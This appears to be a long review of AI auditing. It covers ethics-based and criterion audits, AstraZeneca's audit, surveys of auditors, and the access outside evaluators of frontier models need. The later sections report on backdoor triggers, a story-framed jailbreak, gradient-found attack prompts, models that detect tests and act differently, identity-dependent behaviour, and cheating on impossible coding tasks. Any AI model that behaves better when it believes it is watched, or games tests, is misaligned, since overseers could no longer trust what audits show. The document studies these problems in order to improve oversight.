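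Mökander and colleagues reply that an ethics-based audit requires a company to state its principles publicly, which exposes them to scrutiny. This helps only if someone notices what the company left out. Floridi's earlier remedy was stronger. He wanted clear, shared and publicly accepted standards, and recommended the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by a group that included him. The later papers on auditing, which he co-wrote, also suggest these guidelines but let companies write their own. He and his co-authors count this flexibility as an advantage, but it also makes ethics shopping possible.

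Floridi uses "bluewashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, for misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. He notes that such measures often cost a fraction of what it would take to solve the problem. Mökander and colleagues say an audit can help prevent bluewashing only if the auditor is independent and the results are public. Under their definition, an internal unit that reports only to the board can carry out an ethics-based audit. Such an audit may improve the system, but the public can't use it to check the company's claims.

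Companies may also use ethics to avoid regulation, which Floridi calls ethics lobbying. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) calls the same practice "ethics-washing". It cites an ethnographer who found that people at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation needed to hold off the government. A better audit wouldn't solve this and might make it worse, because a company could point to an honest voluntary audit as evidence that a law is unnecessary. Floridi's remedy is to pass good laws, enforce them and expose the lobbying.

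### Who decides between conflicting values?

A list of principles doesn't determine how much of one value to give up for another. For example, a public service that uses more personal data may help each person better but leave them with less privacy. Two auditors with the same principles could approve opposite choices.

Mökander and colleagues reply, much as they do about competing definitions of fairness, that an audit can at least make the choice visible and record the reasons for it. They also want the audit to give the people affected a voice, and they warn against rejecting a system for faults that are worse in the human process it would replace. In the companion paper, they add that matching human performance is necessary but not sufficient, because automation may have side effects that only better performance could offset.

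This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open who should make the choice. The same paper calls the ranking of conflicting values a political question, yet argues that organisations should be free to make their own trade-offs within the law. It also recommends that regulators give guidance on conflicts such as accuracy against privacy. The more guidance regulators give, the closer the ethical baseline comes to a regulatory one. That may be acceptable, since voters can replace a legislature that makes poor trade-offs, but a rejected loan applicant has no such power over a bank.

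### Constraints that the proponents concede

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge six kinds of constraint on ethics-based auditing, and discuss some of them in pairs.

| Constraints | What limits the audit | What the authors suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about principles; values conflict; indirect effects are hard to measure; simplified explanations lose information | Balance ethical alignment with tolerance for different views, since no technical or political fix exists |
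| Technical | Complex models are hard to interpret; audits can expose personal data; developers keep changing the software; laboratory tests may not predict real behaviour | Secure access for auditors, snapshots of software in development, monitoring of systems in use |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden small companies more; companies are under pressure to innovate quickly; auditees may cheat; powerful companies may weaken the standards | Distribute costs and benefits fairly; align incentives with ethical goals |
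| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who should audit whom; auditors may lack information, staff or computing power; AI crosses national borders | A public body to oversee auditors; harmonised rules |

Most of these constraints affect other audits too. The paper's example of cheating is Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during tests. Those tests had numerical limits, so even a precise baseline doesn't prevent cheating by an auditee that can detect when it is being tested.

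The conceptual constraints are the strongest objection to an ethical baseline specifically. They are also expected to last, whereas future research may relax the technical constraints.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues developed an alternative called a "criterion audit", which they model on financial auditing. An independent outsider determines whether a system meets a "normative framework's" requirements, such as those of a law. The criteria must be standardised and public, and a system has to meet all of them to comply. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to be accredited.

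This approach addresses several objections to ethics-based auditing because a system can receive a clear fail, the company doesn't write its own criteria, and the public can see the outcome.

A compliance audit can be only as good as the law or standard behind it. Lam and colleagues found this when they developed criteria for auditing compliance with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The only analysis that the law explicitly required was a statistical comparison of how the tools affected different groups. They considered this inadequate, so they went beyond the law's explicit terms and added criteria on governance and risk assessment, which make up 6 of their 14 main criteria. To show why, they describe a hypothetical hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page, so a comparison that ignores the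 order of candidates could miss the bias.

Under a criterion audit, companies can still look for a lenient auditor, even if they can't choose convenient principles. Accountants call this "opinion shopping". Lam and colleagues warn that an auditing firm with strict standards may lose business as a result. Readers may also have trouble interpreting the verdict, because AI auditors have no widely adopted equivalent of the four defined types of opinion that financial auditors use. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their employer has a business interest in the spread of audits, although most of the weaknesses they admit would be unlikely to help it sell audits.

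The criterion audit and the ethics-based audit can overlap. A normative framework could consist of ethical principles, provided that someone other than the auditee turned them into public criteria. IEEE's certification programme already does this in part. The remaining disagreement is over whether an audit must end in a verdict. Customers and regulators usually need one, but developers who want to improve a system may learn more from an open discussion.

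### The capability approach

Ratti and Graves would keep the discussion but replace the principles. They draw on the capability approach, a theory of well-being and justice developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The approach distinguishes what people achieve from what they are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a life with dignity requires, including bodily health and affiliation with other people.

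Whether a technology expands someone's capabilities depends on "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that allow the person to benefit from it. A bicycle is far more useful in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in a desert. An auditor should therefore ask which conversion factors a system's designers assumed its users would have.

Ratti and Graves apply this question to a widely used American health-risk algorithm, which other researchers had analysed in 2019. The algorithm used spending on health care as a proxy for medical need, and rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Its predictions had appeared unbiased because they were accurate about spending. But spending reflects need only among people who can get care, which depends on factors such as insurance, income and where they live. A technical audit that tested only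 whether the algorithm predicted spending accurately would have passed it, while asking about conversion factors would have given an auditor a reason to question the proxy.

The proposed audit is internal and has four steps:

1. The developers document how they built the system, from defining the problem to validating the model.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that involve conversion factors, using terms that the auditor has chosen.
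3. Internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, analyse these passages. They may also use fairness tests to see whether the system excludes particular groups.
4. The auditors and developers discuss the results, for example in a workshop, and consider how to change the design.

Ratti and Graves illustrate the procedure with an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select those most likely to benefit. The designers may have assumed that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people without secure housing. They may also have left out scanned records because these contain gaps and errors. If such records come mainly from poorer areas, the system will have little data on the people who live there. Missing test results also need careful interpretation, since a patient may have ignored medical advice or had no transport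 to the clinic.

These questions are much more specific than "Is the system just?", and they direct the auditor to particular decisions about data and design. But the approach shares some difficulties with the principles it would replace. Someone still has to accept Nussbaum's list. She holds that everyone should reach a threshold level of each capability, but Ratti and Graves admit that the threshold is unclear, so an auditor would struggle to say when a system had failed. She also rules out trade-offs between central capabilities, which is little help to a company that can't fully protect them all. Ratti and Graves avoid this problem by considering only health. Their meal company is also invented, so the example can't show whether developers would change a real product after such a workshop.

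Ratti and Graves still accept principles as part of the basis for binding regulation, and recommend capabilities for the everyday decisions of developers that regulation doesn't cover. They also think their approach could help a company choose between competing measures of fairness. An internal audit of this kind could also supply material for a criterion audit. For example, once developers have learned that spending is a poor proxy for medical need, a standards body could require evidence that a health system's proxy works for people with little access to care, and an outside auditor could check that evidence.

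## What happened when companies tried ethics-based audits?

Most writing on ethics-based auditing describes how an audit ought to work. The most detailed account of a real audit is Mökander and Floridi's *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), which describes how AstraZeneca, a company with more than 76,000 employees, prepared for an audit and went through it in late 2021. Two broader studies of auditors help show whether AstraZeneca's experience was unusual.

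### AstraZeneca's audit

AstraZeneca uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and decide which reports of side effects need attention first. In November 2020 its board published ethical principles stating that the company's AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document then broke each principle down into commitments, some of them still quite loose. Under fairness, for example, the company would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can ask how a team collected its data, but it is hard to show that the team broke a commitment that only requires it to try.

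These principles were the baseline for the audit. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the work and an outside firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi can't name the firm because of a non-disclosure agreement, but they describe it as a leading professional services company and an independent third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* would class it as a second-party auditor. Either way, the audit was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, so it gave outsiders little help in checking the company's claims.

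The audit took 14 weeks. The auditors reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then looked at selected projects in depth. They relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not examine any code, datasets or outputs. This surprised some of the staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, and followed up on the answers instead of using a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts debated how to measure a model's properties.

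They argue that this approach requires less access to confidential material than a code audit and can improve the systems a company builds later, but they concede that it can't verify claims about the effects of AI systems over time. For example, the auditors could have confirmed that AstraZeneca had a procedure for checking its side-effects software without learning whether the software missed reports of serious side effects.

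AstraZeneca's staff spent about 2,000 hours on the 14-week audit, equivalent to three or four people working on it full time. The auditor's fee was additional, according to *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper co-written by three AstraZeneca employees. The company also had about four full-time staff introducing AI governance in 2020 and 2021.

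Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch", so one with technical tests would presumably cost more. They argue that companies still have good reason to pay, since a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix during testing as during design. But they didn't measure any savings at AstraZeneca, and it isn't obvious how an audit that doesn't test software would find bugs.

The reported changes came mostly from preparing for the audit. Managers who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas had an incentive to develop procedures to show that they followed those principles. One employee said that working with the AI ethics team had "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", though that team was internal to the company. Several people worried that colleagues were focusing too much on the audit itself.

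Mökander and Floridi say AstraZeneca received valuable feedback, but they don't list the auditors' findings or say which recommendations the company adopted. Mökander writes in his thesis that AstraZeneca struggled to act on the results, among other things.

### Four difficulties

AstraZeneca lets its business areas run themselves, which made it hard to apply common standards. Research and development builds many of its own AI systems, and its staff tended to think of risks to patients. Commercial staff mostly use analytics software and thought of financial or contractual risks. The auditors kept the same objective across the company but varied how they checked whether each area met it.

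The two papers give different advice about which parts of an audit to standardise. Mökander and Floridi recommend uniform procedures for checking compliance with the law, and local ones for open-ended questions about risk. The companion paper points out that laws vary between countries and sectors, so a multinational may not be able to check compliance the same way everywhere. It recommends harmonised risk audits instead. Both papers would let each business area interpret risk in its own way, and neither explains how a board could then compare the results.

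Common standards are even harder to apply to systems from outside suppliers. Neither AstraZeneca nor its auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained their systems. One employee told the auditors of trying and failing to get the training data for one system. Exempting such systems would give managers a reason to outsource their riskiest projects, so Mökander and Floridi want companies to write their ethical requirements into procurement rules and contracts.

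AstraZeneca also struggled to decide what counted as AI. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden long-established methods with paperwork. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale statistical analysis. The company settled the matter with examples: an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial is in scope, but a routine statistical test during data analysis is not.

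This was practical, but it made a complete inventory of the company's AI systems hard to compile. The auditors therefore relied on the business areas to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. Managers could have put forward their best-run projects, and the auditors had no full list to check the selection against. Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone did this, but the possibility is a serious weakness in an audit meant to find out whether the company followed its principles.

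AstraZeneca was slow to communicate its principles internally. It took more than six months to agree on them and another year to embed them, and parts of the company were still unaware of the compliance document at the time of the audit. Mökander and Floridi found that staff paid more attention when senior executives supported the message and when it related to their daily work.

The fourth difficulty was measuring outcomes. The auditors' measures were meant to show whether teams followed good software development practice and had suitable safeguards. Mökander and Floridi cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target. They conclude that the main purpose of measures in this kind of work is to prompt ethical discussion and inform design, not to decide whether a system is ethical. Such measures may suit developers, but a board cannot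 use them to tell whether the company's systems treat patients any better than before. A reader of the study also cannot tell whether the audit led to redesign, which was one of the seven criteria that Mökander and colleagues had set for audits.

The companion paper's list of difficulties leaves out communication and adds the tension between managing risk and encouraging innovation. AstraZeneca trains AI systems to detect how patients respond to treatment, partly to find out whether drugs are safe. Delaying such a system for more checks could harm patients, so the cautious choice is not always obvious.

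### What a single case can show

The AstraZeneca study shows that a large company can complete an ethics-based audit. It also shows roughly how much work the audit takes and what gets in the way. It doesn't show that the audit made any AI system safer or fairer. Mökander and Floridi didn't study the effects on AI systems because the ethical risks of particular systems are hard to assess. They also had no similar company without an audit for comparison. In the same period, AstraZeneca introduced a handbook on responsible AI, a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advice service, any of which might have caused an improvement.

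The study is much stronger as a description of what happened inside the company. Over 12 months, Mökander joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each. However, AstraZeneca funded his doctorate, and its staff often asked him for advice on matters such as the scope of the audit he was studying. He says he directed them to published sources and kept his opinions to himself, but his responses could still have influenced the audit. The funding is a reason for caution about the favourable findings, but less so about the reported difficulties, which the company had little to gain from publicising.

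Mökander and Floridi consider AstraZeneca highly representative of large firms that have adopted ethical principles. But the companion paper gives reasons to think that drug companies are better prepared than most. They have long handled sensitive data under close regulation, and many approaches to AI ethics borrow from medical ethics. A retailer or a bank might find the same audit harder. A start-up would have less trouble agreeing on common standards, but could hardly spare 2,000 hours.

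### What other auditors examine

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) invited 100 auditors and interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022. The interviewees worked at 23 organisations in seven countries. Five of the organisations had internal auditors, and the other 18 audited other companies. Most of these external auditors were second-party, and they often combined auditing with consulting and hoped for further work, so the interviews provide much more evidence about hired consultants than about independent outsiders.

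*Who Audits the Auditors?* covers a wider field, including audits that are not ethics-based. It catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. Only 56 of those surveyed had taken part in an audit, and many of the figures are based on answers from 43 to 46 of them. Most respondents were in the United States or Europe.

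The audits that Schiff and colleagues heard about focused on bias, privacy and explainability. Auditors put more effort into identifying risks and testing models than into reducing the risks they found. They most often tested models by comparing results for different groups. Clients usually wanted an audit because they expected new laws, especially the European Union's AI Act, which also shaped what they asked auditors to check. This weakens the case that an ethical baseline adds something to a legal one. If an "ethics audit" takes its topics from forthcoming legislation and doesn't examine whether a system does any good, it is close to an early compliance audit.

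The auditors who responded to the survey similarly favored things they could calculate. Of these auditors, 77% assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and the same share assessed the quality of training data. Only 51% checked whether people had a way to report harm, and fewer than 40% looked at protection for whistleblowers, one of the points where Mökander and colleagues want an audit to prompt ethical reflection.

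Auditors had few agreed standards. Of those surveyed, 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Schiff and colleagues saw some progress, since their interviewees could name dozens of laws, standards and frameworks. But the auditors still complained that even common problems such as algorithmic bias had no agreed tests. Many clients also had no list of their models or record of where their data came from, so AstraZeneca's lack of an inventory was not unusual. One external auditor said that her clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits".

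### Consultation and disclosure

The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed mostly dealt with data scientists, engineers, managers, and legal and risk staff. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases. In the survey, 19 of 46 auditors (41%) said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may explain part of this gap. Even when consultation takes place, it may not change the AI system. The head of internal auditing at a social media company had seen many workshops lead to sticky notes and a few product tweaks, but had never seen the results reach the model, code or data.

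Almost every audit in the interview study ended in a technical report, nearly always for readers inside the company. Of the 43 auditors the survey asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Yet 82% of all respondents, including those who weren't auditors, thought the law should require some disclosure. They were split almost evenly between publishing only the main measurements and publishing the full code, methods and outcomes.

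Most of the audits in the interview study therefore had neither an independent auditor nor public results, the two safeguards against bluewashing that Mökander and colleagues call for.

Third-party auditors were more open about their results. Half of those surveyed said they always disclosed them, while internal and second-party auditors reported that they often could not. But half of the third-party auditors also lacked data or technical access they needed, as did 58% of second-party auditors, which suggests that a contract with the company does not guarantee access. No internal auditor reported this problem. These percentages come from very small groups, since the survey reached only 12 internal, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

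### Do these audits reduce harm?

When Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they measured success, many had no specific measure, and some had not thought about the question before. Others pointed to a completed report, better awareness of the issues or a client who adopted their recommendations. One auditor came closest to a before-and-after measurement. He said his team had removed 20 features (pieces of input data) from a model and adjusted its settings, which left it with "far less disparate impact", meaning a smaller gap between groups. This may have been a real improvement, but he was describing his own team's work, and a smaller gap in a test doesn't show how the model affected people afterwards.

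In the survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that companies did not carry out. When asked what they lacked, 28 of 43 named a commitment by the auditee to fix problems within a set time. Many auditors would also have struggled to notice an improvement, because 35% of them either did not know about systems for reporting AI harm or did not use them in their audits. Without a record of complaints from before an audit, an auditor can't tell whether complaints became less common after it.

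Later publications mostly review earlier work or propose new procedures. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a systematic review, found that researchers interpreted ethical principles inconsistently and had no standard methods for applying them. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) still called for standard procedures a year later. *A systematic review of algorithm auditing processes to assess bias and risks* (Funda, 2025) concentrated on techniques for finding bias. *Keeping AI in Check* (Brackmann) proposes a procedure for auditing the ethics of AI systems continuously during development, but bases it on existing literature rather than a trial with a company.

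Verma and colleagues claim that auditing a system early is "far more effective" than dealing with problems after release. However, their two main success stories are public audits of facial analysis and image-cropping software that people were already using, so these examples can't support the comparison.

A short search for studies published in 2025 and 2026 found none that measured harm before and after an ethics-based audit, though one may exist. A company like AstraZeneca could run such a study by auditing its business areas at different times and tracking the same outcome in all of them, such as how often software gave low priority to a side-effect report that a doctor later judged serious. If the error became rarer in the audited areas but not in those still waiting for an audit, the audit would be a plausible cause.

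The main practical obstacle is that AI systems change quickly. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that clients had stopped using several of the systems she had audited before she could examine them again. When she could re-examine a system, the measures from a year earlier were often out of date.

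## How much must an outside auditor be able to see?

AstraZeneca's auditors read documents and interviewed staff but never tested the company's software. Outside evaluators of frontier AI can usually test a model but see little of the company that built it. Each kind of access leaves some faults undetectable, so a clean report means little unless the reader knows what the auditor could examine.

### Five levels of access

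Anyone can start with public information, such as a company's safety policy and the "system card" that developers often publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. An auditor who compares the two may find that the company promised a test and never reported the result, but can't see unfavourable results that the company kept to itself.

An auditor with black-box access, who can only enter inputs and see outputs, might discover that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison but complies when asked for the recipe as part of a story. Backdoors are much harder to find. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase that an auditor is unlikely to type by chance.

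The next level is access to the inside of the model. An auditor can study its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while handling a particular input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls full access of this kind "white-box" and partial access "grey-box". White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, or train it further. Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge behind them, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can make that knowledge accessible again. But the weights don't show where the training data came from or whether the company had a right to use it.

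To find harmful training material and likely sources of bias, an outside auditor needs the training data and the developer's documents. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Documents may also show that the people who helped train a model came from one narrow group, which helps the auditor decide what biases to look for. However, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that documents describe how safeguards should work, not how they work in practice.

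Interviews and decision records can fill some of this gap, for example by showing that managers released a model before the safety team had finished its tests. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. Even with that access, an auditor could miss a training run if everyone who knew about it kept quiet. To find it, the auditor would need a reliable account of how the company had used its computing hardware.

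### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than give an AI system inputs and check its outputs, mainly because the system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Tests can prove that a system has a fault but not that it has none, however many it passes. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor chose. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw.

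A black-box auditor can't separate the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if the company later loosens the filter, because the model might then answer the request. The auditor can't rely on asking the model for its reasons, since language models tend to give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. If an audit finds failures but not their cause, the developer may train the model on the failed examples and leave the problem in place.

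White-box access makes the search for faults more efficient. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and a program can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. The prompts it finds often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an openly available model. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also shows that auditors with only black-box access can sometimes use attacks developed on another model.

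A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Black-box tests can only produce examples in which it doesn't. If the auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations, and the classifier can't tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than the black-box examples, though a better classifier might still detect the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and hard to apply thoroughly to large models.

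One blogger who does black-box audits for a living did not accept the argument. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger had hoped to learn what more access would make possible, but came away unimpressed and thought the paper showed what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the method works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and gives concrete evidence about the system.

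How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. A lender's approval rates are outputs, so an auditor can measure a gap between groups without seeing inside the model. A developer's claim that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon covers every possible prompt, and perhaps modified copies of the model too, so black-box tests can't support it on their own. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, which would help readers of both kinds of audit.

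### Auditing the whole company

Full access to one model can still mislead an auditor about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: the auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the overall risk. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The company has many models, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one. An internal model may have wider permissions than the public chatbot.
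- The company changes the system around the model after the audit, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of software that lets it take a long series of actions.
- The company protects its public product well but stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

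They therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and other software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) compare as follows.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What could stay hidden |
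|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problems, but relied heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; incident and decision records; staff interviews | The conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
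| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The conclusions are highly likely to be true | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The conclusions hold even if the company takes every chance to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

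A company audited at a high level may still be unsafe, and an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that its safeguards are very poor. A low level limits what the auditor can reasonably say. After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it can't.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those within three months of the state of the art. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible when they wrote, so nobody has tested whether these levels would provide the intended confidence.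 The proposal also serves an advocate's interest. Fortune (2026) reported that it came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits and employs the lead author.

### Access in practice

In December 2025, black-box access was still the norm. Evaluators who could test a model before its release seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. They focused on what models could do and much less on whether safeguards worked. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

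Evaluators also ran into practical problems. Developers limited the number of queries so tightly that large tests became impractical, or updated a model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. Some switched to a weaker version of the model when their servers were busy, without telling anyone. Companies often declined to rule out training on the evaluators' questions, and such training would spoil the questions for later tests.

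Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks, because developers may already have used the model internally for a long time.

Access has since improved at some companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of employee-like access.

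### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to a developer's own safety work. One of the three uses it lists is confirmation, in which an assessor checks the developer's tests by repeating them, reviewing the methods, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous ability, the assessor might repeat those tests first. The assessor might also ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles.

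The Forum calls the second use robustness. The assessor applies their own methods and may try to defeat the model's safeguards as a criminal would. In the third use, supplementation, the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

The Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and that developers should protect sensitive property such as training data and weights. Brundage and colleagues also think access should be proportionate, but they start from what the auditor needs to reach a sound conclusion. In practice, the two positions differ on who decides what is necessary. A developer with the final say could withhold evidence that would reveal a fault, perhaps without realising it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose rapid, independent mediation of disputes. If a company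 still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. Details of how safeguards work could help people evade them. Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything, and adds that information about its training and computing power is commercially sensitive. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict who can see some material, and an auditor who works for several competitors could pass ideas from one to another.

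None of this requires developers to keep auditors out. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection.

One technical safeguard is an interface that lets auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the model. This is called "de facto white-box access". It is difficult to design because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the model's weights from other values the interface reveals. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

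Physical protection means having auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors similarly work on site at nuclear facilities. Legal protection includes confidentiality agreements and penalties for breaking them. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

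A secure environment can protect the audit too, if it prevents the developer from watching the tests and preparing its model for the next round. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried hardware that keeps both the model and the evaluator's tests private, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the company removed a passage to protect the public or to protect itself. The company can partly solve this by letting the auditor read the full text and comment publicly on the cuts, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its report on sabotage risk.

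### Why test results may not predict behaviour in use

More access doesn't guarantee that a test resembles real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether AI models disclose what they are when people ask. People's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones, and the wording and context affected the answers more than the choice of model did. An auditor who used only machine-written questions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about all the models.

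Models can also recognise a test, and may then behave better than usual or hide an ability. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me", during a test of whether it would flatter users' political views. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme studied 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

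This weakens one of the arguments for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* assumes that their results accurately show how a system would behave in practice, which is true only if the system behaves the same way during testing. Anthropic gave a similar caution about its own audits in July 2026, writing that the importance of a worrying transcript depends on whether the situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way there.

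A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported on a project with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. They presented Claude models with the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI figures, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and they graded answers slightly more harshly.

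These average effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and they were much larger for a few safety researchers. Zhong and colleagues then tested one such identity on 24 models from several developers. Of these, 22 reported less confidence to that user than to an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Most of the newest models hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so an auditor who read the reasoning would probably miss the effect.

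Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, but they still complicate audits. Auditors often build tests around invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that depends on real ones. An auditor with a well-known name may also get different answers from those ordinary users get.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples of real use, which can show how common a known fault is, and artificial tests, which can reveal faults that haven't yet caused harm.

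### AI models as auditors

Human auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so developers and researchers increasingly use AI models to help. In Petri, a leading tool, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the users and software in it, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the target's behaviour.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the scores depend on the set-up. In one experiment, they scored cheating on impossible programming tasks from 1 (no sign of cheating) to 10 (the most). The table gives average scores for one target model, Grok 4.5, over 20 runs in each case.

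| Extra material for the auditor model | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real codebase to draw on | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Transcripts of the target's earlier tests | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The same model could therefore look almost blameless or thoroughly dishonest, depending on who audited it and what material they had. Most of the increase in the last row seems to have come from a short description of the earlier tests, included with the transcripts. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used a different version of the scenario. The extra material had no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied.

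The judge models agreed with each other only moderately, and GPT-5.6's own safeguards blocked some of the audits. Slater and colleagues recommend pilot runs with several auditor models. A low score from a single set-up could mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor was bad at eliciting misbehaviour.

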